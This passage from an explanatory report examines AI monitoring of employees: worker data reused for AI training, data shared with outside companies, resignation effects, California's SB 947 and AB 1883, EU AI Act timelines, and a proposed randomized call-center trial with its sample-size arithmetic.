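This kind of reuse gives workers a new reason to hold back. A worker who finds a way to finish a task in half the time does better to keep it secret if the employer might double the target, which economists call the ratchet effect, or teach the method to software that replaces the worker. The older trials didn't test reuse for AI training, so they may overstate the gains from monitoring in jobs where skill matters. An employer's promises about how it will use the data may not help, just as a promise to judge only accuracy didn't reassure the freelancers in Almog's experiment.

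Reuse also gives employers a reason to collect data even if monitoring doesn't improve anyone's work. And the data may not stay with the employer. An investigation by three American universities, cited by ABC News, found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. If performance scores ever reached workers' next employers in this way, misconduct would become riskier, but a false accusation would also do more damage.

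### Fewer jobs without monitoring

When the Chinese factory added inspections, workers who disliked them could look for a job elsewhere. Avoiding monitoring by changing jobs gets harder as more firms adopt it. *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites the OECD survey, in which more than 70% of managers overall said their firm used at least one automated management tool, though many jobs at those firms may still be unmonitored.

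Widespread AI monitoring should cause fewer resignations than a trial at a single firm would suggest, because workers would have fewer unmonitored jobs to move to. Suppose 12 in 100 workers would leave a monitored job for an unmonitored one, but three-quarters of similar jobs are also monitored. If only a quarter of the 12 find an unmonitored job, three resign and nine unhappy workers stay. Stress or quiet resistance among those who remain should therefore be greater than the trial would suggest, and a low resignation rate would be weak evidence that staff accept monitoring.

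### What the law requires

California passed four laws on AI at work in 2026. Lansing reports that one bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and another concerns research and information about layoffs caused by AI.

SB 947, the law on discipline, takes effect on July 1, 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person has to corroborate the result, for example by checking the employee's work or interviewing witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, the employer must drop it. The employer must also notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the data the system used. Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty.

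How much this protects workers depends on the reviewer. In the example of 590 flags, a careful reviewer who upheld every real case and rejected 90% of the false ones would raise the share of correct accusations from 16% to 66%. One who trusted the software and rejected only half of the false ones would raise it to 28%. The rule also may not cover scores that only reduce a bonus, unless the reduction counts as discipline.

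California's AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer people's emotional state or to collect data from their nervous system. Other monitoring remains legal, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). The sentiment scores common in British call centers would probably be illegal in California. The state's laws generally take effect the following January 1, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, so AB 1883 would take effect on January 1, 2027. California employers must also follow anti-discrimination rules on automated decisions that took effect in October 2025 (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

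The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, with some exceptions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*). Its main rules on employment cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's (2026) summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. The Commission's examples exclude from this category a tool that gives employees feedback on voluntary training and plays no part in judging their job performance.

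Those high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An employer that installs a system before the deadline could therefore avoid the rules for years.

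Once the rules apply, employers will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and monitor how well it performs. *Recital 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says that workers and their representatives need to know about planned high-risk systems. The legal researcher Zahra Yusifli argues that the Act treats AI too much like a product with safety defects and does too little about employers' power over workers.

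The two California laws and the AI Act do not require employers to show that monitoring improves output, safety or health. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and their makers to state how accurate they are. But a system can score calls accurately and still drive out good staff without improving the service. Doubts about whether the technology works played some part in AB 1883. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill called the practices the bill targeted "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable".

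### A trial that could settle most of this

A large call-center company would be a good place to test AI monitoring, because it has many similar sites and already records its calls. Researchers would randomly assign whole sites to one of four groups.

| Group | Who reviews the calls | How managers use the results |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Supervisors, as before | As before |
| Human sample | Trained reviewers, 10% of calls | Coaching, pay and discipline |
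| AI coaching | AI, all calls | Coaching only |
| AI discipline | AI, all calls | Coaching, pay and discipline |

Comparing the two AI groups would show what pay and discipline add to coaching. Comparing AI discipline with the human sample would show whether having AI review every call is better than having people check a few. A person would confirm any penalty in both groups, so the trial would meet rules like California's.

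Suppose 30% of workers normally quit each year and monitoring raises that to 35%. Randomizing individuals, researchers would need about 1,370 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomizing sites multiplies this number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of workers per site and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between sites. With 100 workers per site and a ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is about 2. Each group then needs 28 sites, for a total of 112 sites and 11,200 workers. The wellness trial at BJ's had more sites than that.

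The trial should run for at least two years, because the effects of monitoring can take that long to start fading, as they did in the hospital study. The researchers could then switch off the new monitoring at a randomly chosen half of the sites and follow everyone for another year. That would show whether workers keep their better habits or end up doing worse than before.

As in the better test of the police software, the main measure of quality would be ratings by trained people who don't know which group a call came from, not the software's own scores. Company records would show how often customers called back with the same problem, and how many workers resigned or took sick leave. Outside researchers would ask about stress and keep individual answers from the employer. They would also survey people who had left, and the main analysis would include everyone employed at the start. They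 would publish their methods and the main outcomes they planned to measure in advance.

The human ratings would also show the software's error rates. Raters would need to hear unflagged calls as well as flagged ones to find misconduct the software missed. They should oversample the flagged calls, since 1,000 calls chosen at random might include only ten cases of misconduct.

Even this trial would be too small to measure serious injuries, and call centers are a poor place to study them. A trucking or warehouse company would have to run a larger version. One company's trial also could not show what happens when nearly every employer monitors its staff. Researchers could get some evidence by checking whether monitoring causes fewer resignations and more stress at sites where most other local employers also monitor.
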